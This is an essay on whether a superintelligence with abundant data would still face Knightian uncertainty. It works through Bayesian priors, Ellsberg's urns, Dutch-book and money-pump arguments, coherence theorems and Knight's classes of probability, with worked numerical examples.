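# Whether a Superintelligence with Abundant Data Would Still Face Knightian Uncertainty

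## Risk, uncertainty and what a superintelligence is assumed to have

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which no well-grounded numerical probability is available. It is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know or can measure the odds. A roulette wheel poses a risk. Whether a peace treaty will hold for thirty years seems different, because people have opinions about it but no frequency data to show that one probability is right and nearby ones are wrong. Economists, statisticians and philosophers since Knight have argued about whether Knightian uncertainty belongs to the evidence itself or only to reasoners with limited memory and time. Imagining a superintelligence, a reasoner far more able than any human, lets them ask whether any Knightian uncertainty would remain without those limits.

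### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences over a full list of rival possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The second is that, when evidence arrives, the reasoner must set the credence in every possibility it excludes to 0, then scale up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

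The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had an example small enough to work in the head. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, in English 1902) he imagined three urns, A, B and C, one with only black balls and two with only white. What is the probability that a ball from C will be black? With nothing to favour any urn, it is 1/3. Now someone looks into A and finds white balls. "A is the black urn" falls to zero, and the credences for B and C, 1/3 each, scale up to 1/2. If B also turns out to hold white balls, the credence for C goes to 1. Bayes' rule gives the first of these steps in one line:

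P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis that C is the black urn, and E is the evidence that A is white. P(H) is 1/3. P(E | H) is 1, because if C is black then A must be white. P(E) is 2/3, because two of the three urns are white. The new credence in H is therefore (1 × 1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The rule also handles evidence that supports a hypothesis without proving it, which is the usual case outside urn examples.

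Bayes' rule updates credences but does not supply the starting ones, which Bayesians call priors. Suppose a field team has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The two norms alone do not determine whether its members should now be more confident that the next one will be black. Under some coherent priors the credence rises, and under others it stays the same or falls. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, roughly that credence be spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Laplace's opening 1/3 rests on a principle of that sort. He conceded that two people with the same data can reach different results, "especially in very complicated questions." Abundant data alone will not remove that problem, because a Bayesian needs a prior to draw conclusions from data.

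An agent's credences guide its actions through expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, a bet that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Under the standard theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

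That theory requires every credence to be sharp, meaning one exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of the claim that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems about right, it is hard to say what would be wrong with 0.75001. The main alternative is to represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, known as a credal set or an imprecise credence. The set is like a committee that together represents one person's beliefs, where each member has a complete, sharp set of opinions and updates on new evidence in the ordinary way. If the members' credences in some event run from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet that pays 100 dollars if the event happens has an expected utility anywhere from 40 to 60, and no further fact determines which figure is the person's own. Hill (2018)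 observes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that the Bayesian view is the special case in which the set has a single member.

### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known argument that people need the larger set comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In his example, Urn I contains 100 red and black balls, but the bettor knows nothing about the ratio. Urn II contains exactly 50 red and 50 black. The bettor wins 100 dollars if the ball drawn is the colour they bet on, and nothing otherwise.

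| Bet | Payoff if the ball is red | Payoff if the ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Red from Urn I (mix unknown) | 100 dollars | 0 |
| Black from Urn I (mix unknown) | 0 | 100 dollars |
| Red from Urn II (50 and 50) | 100 dollars | 0 |
| Black from Urn II (50 and 50) | 0 | 100 dollars |

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But when offered a bet on red from Urn I or red from Urn II, most choose Urn II, and they choose it again when the bet is on black. Let *r* be such a person's credence that a ball from Urn I will be red. Preferring red from Urn II implies that *r* is below 1/2, but preferring black from Urn II implies that 1 − *r* is below 1/2, and so that *r* is above 1/2, which is a contradiction. A dislike of gambling or a peculiar attitude to money can't explain these choices, since all four bets have the same two prizes and differ only in the chance of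 winning.

Ellsberg collected his responses informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions". A few economists, including Paul Samuelson, never showed the pattern. Others showed it and, after thinking it over, wanted to keep it, including L. J. Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice it violates. Later laboratory work found the pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on imprecise probabilities also cites experiments in which it was less common than its reputation suggests. The same article reports a deflationary reading by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who argue that people are used to being offered bets by someone who knows more than they do, and that a bettor with precise credences may still avoid an urn they suspect is rigged.

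Even if the preference is sincere and reasonable, it is a fact about choice. Someone can assign 1/2 to red in both urns and not care which one the ball comes from. Knight thought that a man who had to bet on the unknown urn would have to act as though the chances were equal. A sharp Bayesian can also distinguish the urns while starting with 1/2 for both. Ten reds in a row, drawn with replacement, would shift her credence about the next draw a good deal for the unknown urn and not at all for the known one. The example establishes that reasonable people may decline to act on a single probability, and that a theory built on single probabilities has to call them irrational, but it does not establish that the evidence forbids assigning one.

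Ellsberg considered a bettor who had drawn a small sample from Urn I, two or four balls, evenly split. People became somewhat less reluctant to bet on the urn, but they would still pay much less than they paid for Urn II. He argued that observations shrink the set of distributions a reasonable person could hold, but that small samples do not shrink it to one. Large samples would, since after a few thousand draws with replacement Urn I is about as well known as Urn II. The urn is an especially easy case for a reasoner with plenty of data, because its contents don't change and every draw bears directly on the next. But Ellsberg also wrote that confidence in an estimate can stay low despite ample information when the information conflicts or when its reliability or relevance is in doubt. He named research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent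 as likely examples.

### Three things a reasoner may lack

The word "uncertain" covers at least three different gaps in what a reasoner has, and it pays to keep them apart.

A reasoner can be uncertain in three ways. With an unpredictable outcome, the reasoner knows the odds but not which outcome will occur. Each face of a fair die has a 1/6 chance, but nobody can say which will come up. With unknown odds, the reasoner knows the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. Someone buying a used car of an obscure make knows that it may break down this winter but has nothing from which to work out the chance. With unlisted possibilities, the reasoner doesn't know what all the possible outcomes are. A couple who in 2019 planned a wedding for the following June would have thought of rain or a late caterer, but they probably didn't consider a government ban on gatherings at all, so they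 didn't give it even a low probability.

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, make a distinction similar to the last of these. They separate uncertainty about the state of the world, which a probability function over possible states can measure, from uncertainty about how to draw up an exhaustive list of states. Other fields have many names for the missing list, and Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect several, including unforeseen contingencies, unawareness, unknowledge and bolts from the blue. Adding an entry for "anything else" would complete the list, but the reasoner would then need a probability for that entry and some idea of how good or bad it would be, and it is not clear where either could come from. However, Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that although nobody can choose what they are unaware of, people do seem to learn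 in which situations their lists tend to fail.

Arguments in this area often prove one of these gaps and then claim another. Ellsberg found an example in the work of the British economist G. L. S. Shackle. Two cricket captains agree to throw a die. If it shows an ace, Australia bats first, and otherwise England does. Shackle held that the only meaningful answer to who will bat first is that we do not know. We do not know the outcome, but we do know the odds, which are five to one on England, and Ellsberg said he would be eager to bet against anyone who thought the two teams equally likely to bat first. The same mistake is harder to see when someone moves from "nobody can predict this" to "no probability applies to it", or from "the odds are anyone's guess" to "anything might happen". The reverse mistake is to assume that having excellent odds for every outcome on a list shows that the list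 is complete.

### Laplace's intellect and a physical one

In his essay on probability, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, for one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. He thought the path of an air molecule is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. On this view, probability reflects partly what we know and partly what we don't, and an intellect that knew everything would have no use for it.

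*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of compute, memory and bandwidth, that is still subject to the physical laws of our universe. The definition is deliberately generous, because any limit on such a reasoner also applies to everything weaker. A data-rich superintelligence would have whatever records and measurements a physical system could gather. It would still know less than Laplace's intellect, because its instruments have finite precision and it has tested its theories only in some regimes. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some imprecision at the scale of atoms, and in chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially, that imprecision can spread to things large enough to matter.

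Laplace's intellect has none of the three gaps. It knows the outcome, so it needs no odds, and it can never meet a possibility that it left off the list. A physical superintelligence could close one gap but not another, so each needs its own argument. Heninger and Johnson hold that in fairly simple chaotic systems the particular outcome may be unpredictable while its statistics are predictable, so the odds can still be known. They add that in messier systems the statistics may also drift unpredictably.

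People use "irreducible" in three senses. Uncertainty can be irreducible for us, because humans lack the ability or the instruments to remove it. Laplace recalled the terror that the comet of 1456 spread through Europe. Edmond Halley later recognised the same comet in the records of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and forecast its next return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759, and observation bore this out. People in 1456 could not have made these predictions, but no law of nature ruled them out. Uncertainty can also be irreducible given the available information. Before anyone looks into Laplace's urns, no amount of intelligence can improve on a probability of 1/3, but looking inside would settle the question. Finally, uncertainty can be irreducible in principle, when no measurement or calculation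 that physics permits would remove it.

By definition, a superintelligence would not face uncertainty that is irreducible only for humans. Abundant data would also remove much of the uncertainty that is irreducible given present information, but not all of it, because some records no longer exist and some events have happened too rarely to leave any. Finding uncertainty that is irreducible in principle would not settle the dispute, because such uncertainty can still be risk. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing could reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the odds very precisely, so this is risk, as in roulette. To show that a superintelligence would still face Knightian uncertainty, one has to show that it could not know the odds or the list of possible outcomes for something that matters.

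Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a reasoner with as much ability and data as physics allows would still face important matters on which its evidence supported no single probability, or on which it could not list the possibilities. Defenders of sharp credences think it would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on imprecise probabilities, they hold that people lack exact credences only because they have limited computing power and limited insight into their own minds, and a superintelligence would not be short of computing power. The economist Kenneth Arrow expressed a related doubt in 1951, remarking that Knight's uncertainties behave in surprisingly many ways like ordinary probabilities. Defenders of sets of probabilities think that even an ideal calculator should sometimes decline to name a number. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's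 historical supplement, thought such a refusal could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" about the evidence. For Shackle, and more recently for the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, the deeper problem is listing the possibilities, because the future contains things that nobody could have written down beforehand, and more data about the past would not reveal them. Others think the answer varies with the subject, so that a superintelligence might have reliable probabilities for next week's weather but no meaningful ones for the politics of the next century.

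## The case that data and ability make a reasoner's probabilities sharp

People who expect a superintelligence to have a sharp probability for everything that matters give three main reasons. Enough data would gradually remove the differences between the priors that reasoners start with. A reasoner without single probabilities would keep losing things it values, so capable reasoners will come to have sharp ones. And everyone has to act eventually, which seems to require settling on a number. These reasons could support the conclusion that a reasoner ought to have sharp probabilities, or that a capable one will come to have them whether or not it ought to. Or they could support only the weaker conclusion that an observer could describe its choices as if it had them, which might be true of a reasoner that never formed a probability.

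### Data

The effect of data is easiest to see for an event that repeats under steady conditions, such as a factory's valves failing the same test. Picture a set of probability functions as a committee again. Each member starts with a guess *t* at the failure rate and treats that guess as if it were worth *s* earlier observations. After *n* tests with *k* failures, the member's credence that the next valve will fail is

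(k + s × t) / (n + s)

If the members' guesses range from 0 to 1, their credences now range from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). That second range is s/(n + s) wide, whatever the number of failures.

Let *s* be 2, so that each guess counts as much as two tests. After 8 tests with 6 failures, the credences run from 0.6 to 0.8, a width of 0.2. After 9,998 tests with 7,498 failures, they run from 0.7498 to 0.75, a width of 0.0002. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if the next valve fails is worth between 60 and 80 dollars after 8 tests. After 9,998 tests, it is worth between 74.98 and 75 dollars, and that two-cent range would affect hardly any decision.

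Rare disasters are harder. If none of the 9,998 valves has failed, the credences for a failure next time run from 0 to 0.0002. That range is as narrow as before, but it runs from "never" to one in 5,000. If a failure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss ranges from $0 to $200,000.

A reasoner also cannot always collect more observations. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the 80 full years from 1946 to 2025 count as trials, the same committee puts the chance of a use next year between 0 and 2/82 (about 2.4 per cent). The most alarmed member gives thirty more years without a use a probability of (80 × 81)/(110 × 111), about 53 per cent, so the committee's credences for at least one use in that time run from 0 to 47 per cent. Defenders of sharp credences could fairly object that counting years uses the evidence crudely. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor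 accident that has never happened from the plentiful failure records of pumps and valves, and a superintelligence could do something similar with the records of false alarms and past crises. That would help, but it would need a model of how such events combine to cause nuclear use, and there are few nuclear crises on which to test the model.

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 extends the argument beyond repeated trials. If two Bayesians watch the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives probability zero to anything to which the other gives a positive probability, then each is certain that their forecasts will merge. This means that as observations accumulate, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the stream shrinks to zero. The observations can be of any kind, and neither Bayesian has to assume fixed odds. But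 the condition is demanding, because it covers claims about the whole infinite stream. Someone who is sure that a coin's long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.5 and someone who is sure that it is exactly 0.6 both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability. They will still never agree about the next toss, since each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other expects. The theorem also puts no limit on how long merging takes. And it applies to two people at a time, so an infinite set of Bayesians may include some whose forecasts are still far apart at any given date.

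So there is good reason to think that if a reasoner's starting hypotheses overlap in this way, its probabilities would nearly agree on subjects with a long enough record. Defenders of sets of probabilities reply that no amount of data would move some priors. Even without such priors, a range 0.0002 wide is not a single number, and the arithmetic does not imply that a reasoner with 8 observations ought to have a single probability.

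### Dutch books

The argument from losses starts with the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will stay dry. She regards 60 dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains, and the same price as fair for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays 120 dollars and collects exactly 100. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 80 dollars, and she would owe him 100.

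A longer version catches people who update by something other than Bayes' rule. In Laplace's example of the three urns, finding white in urn A should move the credence that C is the black urn from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose an agent starts with the right credences but plans to move to 0.6 instead. A bookmaker who knows this makes two deals before anyone looks:

- He pays the agent 50 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if C is the black urn, on the understanding that the sale is void if A turns out to be black.
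- He sells the agent, for 4 dollars, a ticket that pays 6 dollars if A is white.

The agent thinks both prices are fair, because its credence in C given a white A is 1/2 and its credence in a white A is 2/3. If A is black, the first sale is void and the agent loses 4 dollars. If A is white, the agent gains 2 dollars on the small ticket. But it now values the ticket on C at 60 dollars, so it buys the ticket back from the bookmaker at that price, losing 10 dollars on that ticket and 8 dollars overall.

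These are strong reasons to think that a reasoner's credences ought to obey the laws of probability and that it ought to update by Bayes' rule. They don't show that each credence ought to be a single number, because the Dutch book argument assumes that the agent will buy and sell a bet at the same price. Suppose instead that an agent has a set of probability functions, which give rain probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, and accepts a bet only if its expected value is at least zero under every function in the set. The agent will pay at most 40 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains, and it won't sell one for less than 60. No collection of such bets can guarantee it a loss. Each accepted bet has an expected value of at least zero under every function, so the total does too, which would be impossible if a loss were certain.

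Such an agent can still miss a sure gain. Suppose someone offers it the rain ticket and the dry ticket at 45 dollars each. Together they cost 90 dollars and pay 100. If the offers come one at a time, each ticket fails the committee's test, because some member values it at only 40 dollars. An agent that considers only the current offer therefore rejects both tickets and misses the 10-dollar gain. It would buy both if it knew that both offers were coming.

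### Money pumps and the pressure on machines

A money pump exploits an agent's preferences in much the same way. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, he pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for onion and back to mushroom for free. He ends up with what he started with, less a penny. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because he could have done strictly better by keeping the original slice. In the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's version, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

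Both men generalise from such cases to machines. Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent without such vulnerabilities must act as an expected-utility maximiser. Yudkowsky holds that if an agent's choices are not self-defeating, we can view it as weighting its utilities by probabilities. He grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but thinks a powerful machine may still look coherent to us because we could not spot its remaining mistakes.

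Development and selection put pressure on AI systems to have sharp credences. Developers work hard to make systems competent, keep the ones that perform best and abandon the rest, and a system that can be persuaded to give up its resources through a series of small losses is not very competent. If this process produces an agent that maximises expected utility, that agent will have sharp credences, because calculating expected utility requires a single probability for each outcome.

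The philosopher Adam Bales rejects this argument. Harris, summarising Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, lists three claims that would let people predict how advanced AI will behave in this way: it will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and people can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales thinks all three are false. The second claim matters most for sharp credences.

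Elliott Thornley examines it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The theorem that people cite most often comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
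- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

None of these axioms is about exploitation, and the theorem takes the probabilities as given. Savage's theorem derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences, but it too starts from axioms about preference. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

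Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in English need not list them all. He also gave a small theorem that describes an agent by the price it would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If nobody can money-pump the agent, its preferences can't run in a circle. Shah himself pointed out that this description assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every swap. The Dutch book argument likewise assumes that the agent has a price for every ticket, so both arguments start with an agent that is already sharp.

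### Preferences with gaps

For an agent with a set of probabilities, completeness is the axiom that fails. Nau (2006) showed in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that dropping it leads to preferences represented by a convex set of expected utilities, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Thornley tests for a gap in preferences by slightly improving one option. Suppose an agent can have either 50 dollars for certain or a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains. If its credence in rain is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent, and raising the certain sum to 51 dollars makes it prefer the cash. If its credences range from 0.4 to 0.6, the ticket has the higher expected value under some of them and the cash under others, and this is still true at 51 dollars. The agent therefore has no preference between the ticket and either sum, though it prefers 51 dollars to 50.

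That pattern is open to a money pump of its own, which Thornley takes from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson. Offered a choice between 51 dollars and the ticket, the agent may take the ticket, since it doesn't prefer the money. Someone then offers it 50 dollars for the ticket, and it may accept. It now has 50 dollars when it could have had 51.

However, nothing forces the agent to make either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has passed up 51 dollars for the ticket will then refuse 50 and keep the ticket. Following this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. A conflict would arise only if the policy ruled out one of two remaining options for being worse than something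 the agent gave up, and left only an option that was worse still. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than what the agent gave up, and an agent with foresight would not have given it up.

Petersen proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He proposed that an agent should follow any acceptable plan open to it, as long as no other such plan was strictly better at an earlier point. He showed that agents with gaps in their preferences who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance events intervene. An agent that learns of new options midway can still regret a choice, but Petersen notes that this can also happen to agents with complete preferences.

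His proofs concern agents with precise beliefs, whose gaps come from their values. An agent whose gaps come from its beliefs has a further difficulty when it learns something partway through a plan. Suppose it will flip a fair coin and then be offered a 45-dollar ticket that pays 100 dollars if it wins. Heads brings an offer of the rain ticket, and tails the dry ticket. Before the flip, every committee member values the plan of buying whichever ticket is offered at 5 dollars, because a member's optimism about one ticket cancels their pessimism about the other. If the coin lands heads, members with a credence of 0.4 in rain think the rain ticket is a bad buy. An agent that judges each offer afresh by its least favourable member must then drop a plan that every member approved, and it would have paid beforehand to have the result of the flip hidden. An agent that only needs to avoid options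 that every member ranks below some alternative may buy the ticket and keep to its plan. So an agent with a set of probabilities can avoid needless losses, but only under some rules for acting on the set.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences would want to close them anyway. They imagine choosing a pizza together and changing it only when both like the change. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They would do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. If they choose these probabilities so that they end up with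 anchovy as often as before, the only effect is that pepperoni sometimes replaces mushroom. A single agent with two such tendencies could gain by rewriting its preferences in the same way, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that it would continue until an observer could describe it by one utility function.

Part of the loss in this example comes from the veto rule. An agent that could plan a route through anchovy would reach pepperoni without a contract, which is roughly why Petersen thinks Wentworth and Lorell are wrong about dominated strategies. As Wentworth and Lorell say, their argument also needs both parties to agree about which offers are likely to come. Committee members might meet that condition if they disagree only about rain, but perhaps not if they disagree about most of the future. Suppose they do meet it, and the agent commits itself to treating the rain ticket as worth $50.50.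 It will now act as if its credence in rain were 0.505, but that number came from a bargain, settled partly by lot, with no new evidence about the weather. Another agent with the same evidence could have ended up at 0.47.

The pressure on capable agents therefore gives them a reason to avoid circular preferences and combinations of bets that lose for certain, but much less reason to replace a set of probabilities with one. Ability also makes it easier to keep the set. Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down and to think ahead through its future choices, which a superintelligence could do more easily than a human.

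### Having to act

*Risk and uncertainty* (2020), an essay that defends a continuum between well-grounded and poorly grounded probabilities, draws on a series of posts by Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. Soares argues that "Knightian uncertainty" is a label for several states of a limited reasoner. In one, people can't read an exact number off their own feelings, which shift with mood and with the wording of the question. In another, they haven't thought of the right hypothesis, and Soares would reserve some credence for possibilities that haven't occurred to him. He thinks neither state calls for a new kind of uncertainty, and that a person in either one still has to choose what to do.

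Soares gives the example of a tyrannosaur that he would say lived between 66 and 67 million years ago. He would find it ridiculous to be asked for the minute of its birth. But if the survival of the world depended on his naming a minute that the birth was equally likely to precede or follow, he would choose one as carefully as he could. He generally advises working out as many digits as possible, then taking the mean of the credences that still seem reasonable. He also thinks a limited Bayesian can delay, gather information or refuse a suspicious bet. But each of those is itself a choice whose consequences the reasoner has to weigh.

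Soares is right that nobody can opt out of choosing, but it doesn't follow that a choice requires a sharp probability. Thornley makes this point about preferences, arguing that an agent that must pick one of two options may pick arbitrarily without being indifferent between them. Someone forced to name a minute will name one, but it could be one of thousands that the evidence supports equally well. Taking a mean doesn't avoid the problem, because the mean of credences between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.5 only if the reasoner weights them evenly. Soares accepts that for human beings the averaging will itself be vague.

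For a superintelligence, his diagnosis matters more than his advice. If vague credences come only from a reasoner's limits, a reasoner without those limits would have sharp ones. But this assumes that an exact credence always exists for the reasoner to find. A bettor facing Ellsberg's unknown urn could learn more about her own opinions through better introspection, but not how many balls are red.

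The philosopher Dominic Roser, whom *Risk and uncertainty* quotes at length, makes a better case against people who abandon probabilities altogether when the evidence is weak. He compares them to a pilot with poor eyesight who closes her eyes. The essay gives an example of how much even weak evidence can support. Suppose a new virus or military intervention will kill some number of people in the next 20 years. Anyone would be confident that the number is more likely to lie between zero and a million than between a trillion and a trillion plus a million, which is more people than there are. That is a good reason to reject the idea that the reasoner knows nothing, but it is no objection to using a set of probabilities, because every member of any sensible set would make the lower range more likely. A credence of 0.4 to 0.6 also keeps whatever information the evidence supplied, without adding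 more.

That leaves the weaker claim that an observer could describe the agent's choices with sharp probabilities, but more than one probability may fit the same choices. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about prices with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can. Robert accepts every option that costs less than 500,000 dollars per life and rejects every option that costs more than 600,000, and there are no options in between. His choices fit a price of 510,000 dollars per life as well as they fit 590,000, and they don't show whether he has a price in mind. Similarly, an agent that buys the rain ticket at 45 dollars and turns it down at 55 fits any credence from 0.45 to 0.55, and a finite record of bets will usually leave a range like that. Savage could derive one exact probability function from preferences only by assuming that the agent has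 complete preferences over an endlessly fine variety of gambles.

Wentworth raised a related worry about Petersen's agents. Once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete, so an observer might see no difference between it and an agent whose preferences really are complete. Petersen had discussed a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will arrive, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. Thornley's test could distinguish indifference from a gap in the mule's preferences if someone ran it before the mule set off. With an extra handful of hay on the bale, an indifferent mule would go to the hay every time, while a mule with a gap in its preferences might still walk to the water.

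## Knight and Keynes: events with no measurable probability

The arguments for sharp probabilities mostly concern how an agent chooses. Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes cared more about what justifies a probability. In books published in 1921, both argued that people lack the grounds to assign some events any numerical probability, but they gave different reasons. Knight thought that people lacked enough similar cases to count. Keynes thought that the support evidence gives to a conclusion sometimes has no numerical size. More data ought to help with Knight's problem, but it is less obvious that it would help with Keynes's.

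### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. An a priori probability can be calculated from general principles. For example, someone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that a six has a 1/6 chance, and would learn nothing more about that chance by throwing it. Insurers can't calculate how likely a warehouse is to burn down this way, so they count fires among similar buildings, which gives them what Knight called a statistical probability.

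Knight's third kind of probability is the estimate, which people make when they have no valid basis for sorting cases into classes. His example is a manufacturer considering enlarging his factory. The manufacturer works out what he can about costs and sales, but he ends up with an opinion, and he then judges how far to trust it. He may well say he is 70 per cent sure. Knight accepted that people form such numbers and act on them, but he denied that the numbers measure anything, because the decision is too unlike any other for anyone to calculate or count how often such opinions turn out wrong.

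Knight admitted that these kinds shade into one another. No two buildings are exactly alike, but nothing is entirely unique, so people can always find a class of similar cases if they define similarity loosely enough. Someone could count how many factory extensions have succeeded, but Knight doubted that a manufacturer would act on the result. He thought it more useful to look at the manufacturer's own record. Businesses do roughly this whenever they choose a manager or set his pay. But a working life is too short to supply many cases, and someone with a good record in textiles may be a poor judge of railways.

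### Profit

Knight used the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain profit. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what fraction will, so he treats the loss as a cost and passes it on to his customers. The owner of a single building gets much the same result by insuring it.

Suppose a firm hires workers and machines at agreed prices and keeps whatever is left after selling what they make. If every rival knew the product would sell for 1 million dollars, the firms would bid against one another until the workers and machines cost about 1 million, leaving little profit. The same would happen if each venture had an even chance of bringing in 500,000 or 1.5 million dollars, provided the firms knew the odds and could each run many ventures. Knight concluded that profit depends on people having to rely on estimates. If the firm pays only 900,000 dollars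 for workers and machines because its rivals guessed too low, and then sells the product for 1 million, it keeps 100,000, which may reflect good judgement or good luck. Firms can also guess too high, and Knight thought overconfident entrepreneurs could lose money as a group.

An entrepreneur who knew exactly how often his judgement was right, and who made enough decisions, could treat his mistakes as a predictable cost, as the champagne maker treats burst bottles. So true profit, as Knight defined it, requires that people be uncertain how reliable judgement is, or be unable to pool enough decisions.

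### What fuller knowledge would change

Knight's remarks are mixed on how much fuller knowledge could achieve. He attributed the practical limits of knowledge to us, because he thought the universe was knowable to a degree far beyond our power to deal with it. But he also wrote that only an infinite intelligence could grasp all the combinations of objects that bear on a decision. He saw, too, that better classification tends to eliminate probability. If nature follows laws, two men who were exactly alike in exactly the same circumstances would die at the same moment. An insurer who could sort people that finely would have some groups in which everyone died within the year and others in which everyone survived, and would not need probabilities.

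Knight suspected that the world contains some real indeterminacy, perhaps in the human mind, though he granted that people's common sense could differ about this. Calculations about dice and roulette wheels work, and he thought they would not unless the unknown causes really had no bias toward any outcome. He also said that uncertainty cannot be eliminated from business decisions, though research and data can reduce it at a cost.

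Neither line of thought shows that a superintelligence would have to rely on estimates in Knight's sense. It would largely escape the ignorance that comes from having a finite mind, and the kind of indeterminacy Knight found in dice is only risk. His case for lasting uncertainty therefore has to rest on the shortage of like cases, which is what abundant data would change most. Knight also mentioned in passing events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgement, and Townsend et al. (2024) read his true uncertainty as being about what is possible in the first place. His argument about classes does not depend on that reading.

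### The reference-class problem

Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies don't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose a superintelligence has records of 40,000 factory extensions, of which 70 per cent paid off. In the manufacturer's own industry, the figure is 55 per cent of 600. In 12 of those 600 cases, a firm of about his size faced a new foreign rival, and 9 of the 12 extensions paid off, or 75 per cent. These 12 cases are the most like his, but they are too few to give a precise estimate.

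One reasonable method starts from the industry's 55 per cent and adjusts it using the 12 cases. If the industry figure counts for as much as 4 cases, the answer is (9 + 4 × 0.55) / (12 + 4), or 70 per cent. If it counts for as much as 48, the answer is (9 + 48 × 0.55) / (12 + 48), or 59 per cent. The choice between these weights could easily decide whether he builds.

A human analyst might have to guess between 4 and 48, but a superintelligence could find out by checking how far the success rates of thousands of small groups within other industries usually stray from their industry's rate. If they rarely stray far, the industry figure should get a lot of weight. It could also find useful classes that no human had thought of, and it could treat its own forecasts as a class, as Knight suggested doing with a manager's decisions. Without the limit of a forty-year career, it could score millions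 of forecasts against what happened. For decisions as ordinary as a factory extension, Knight's estimates would probably turn into statistical probabilities.

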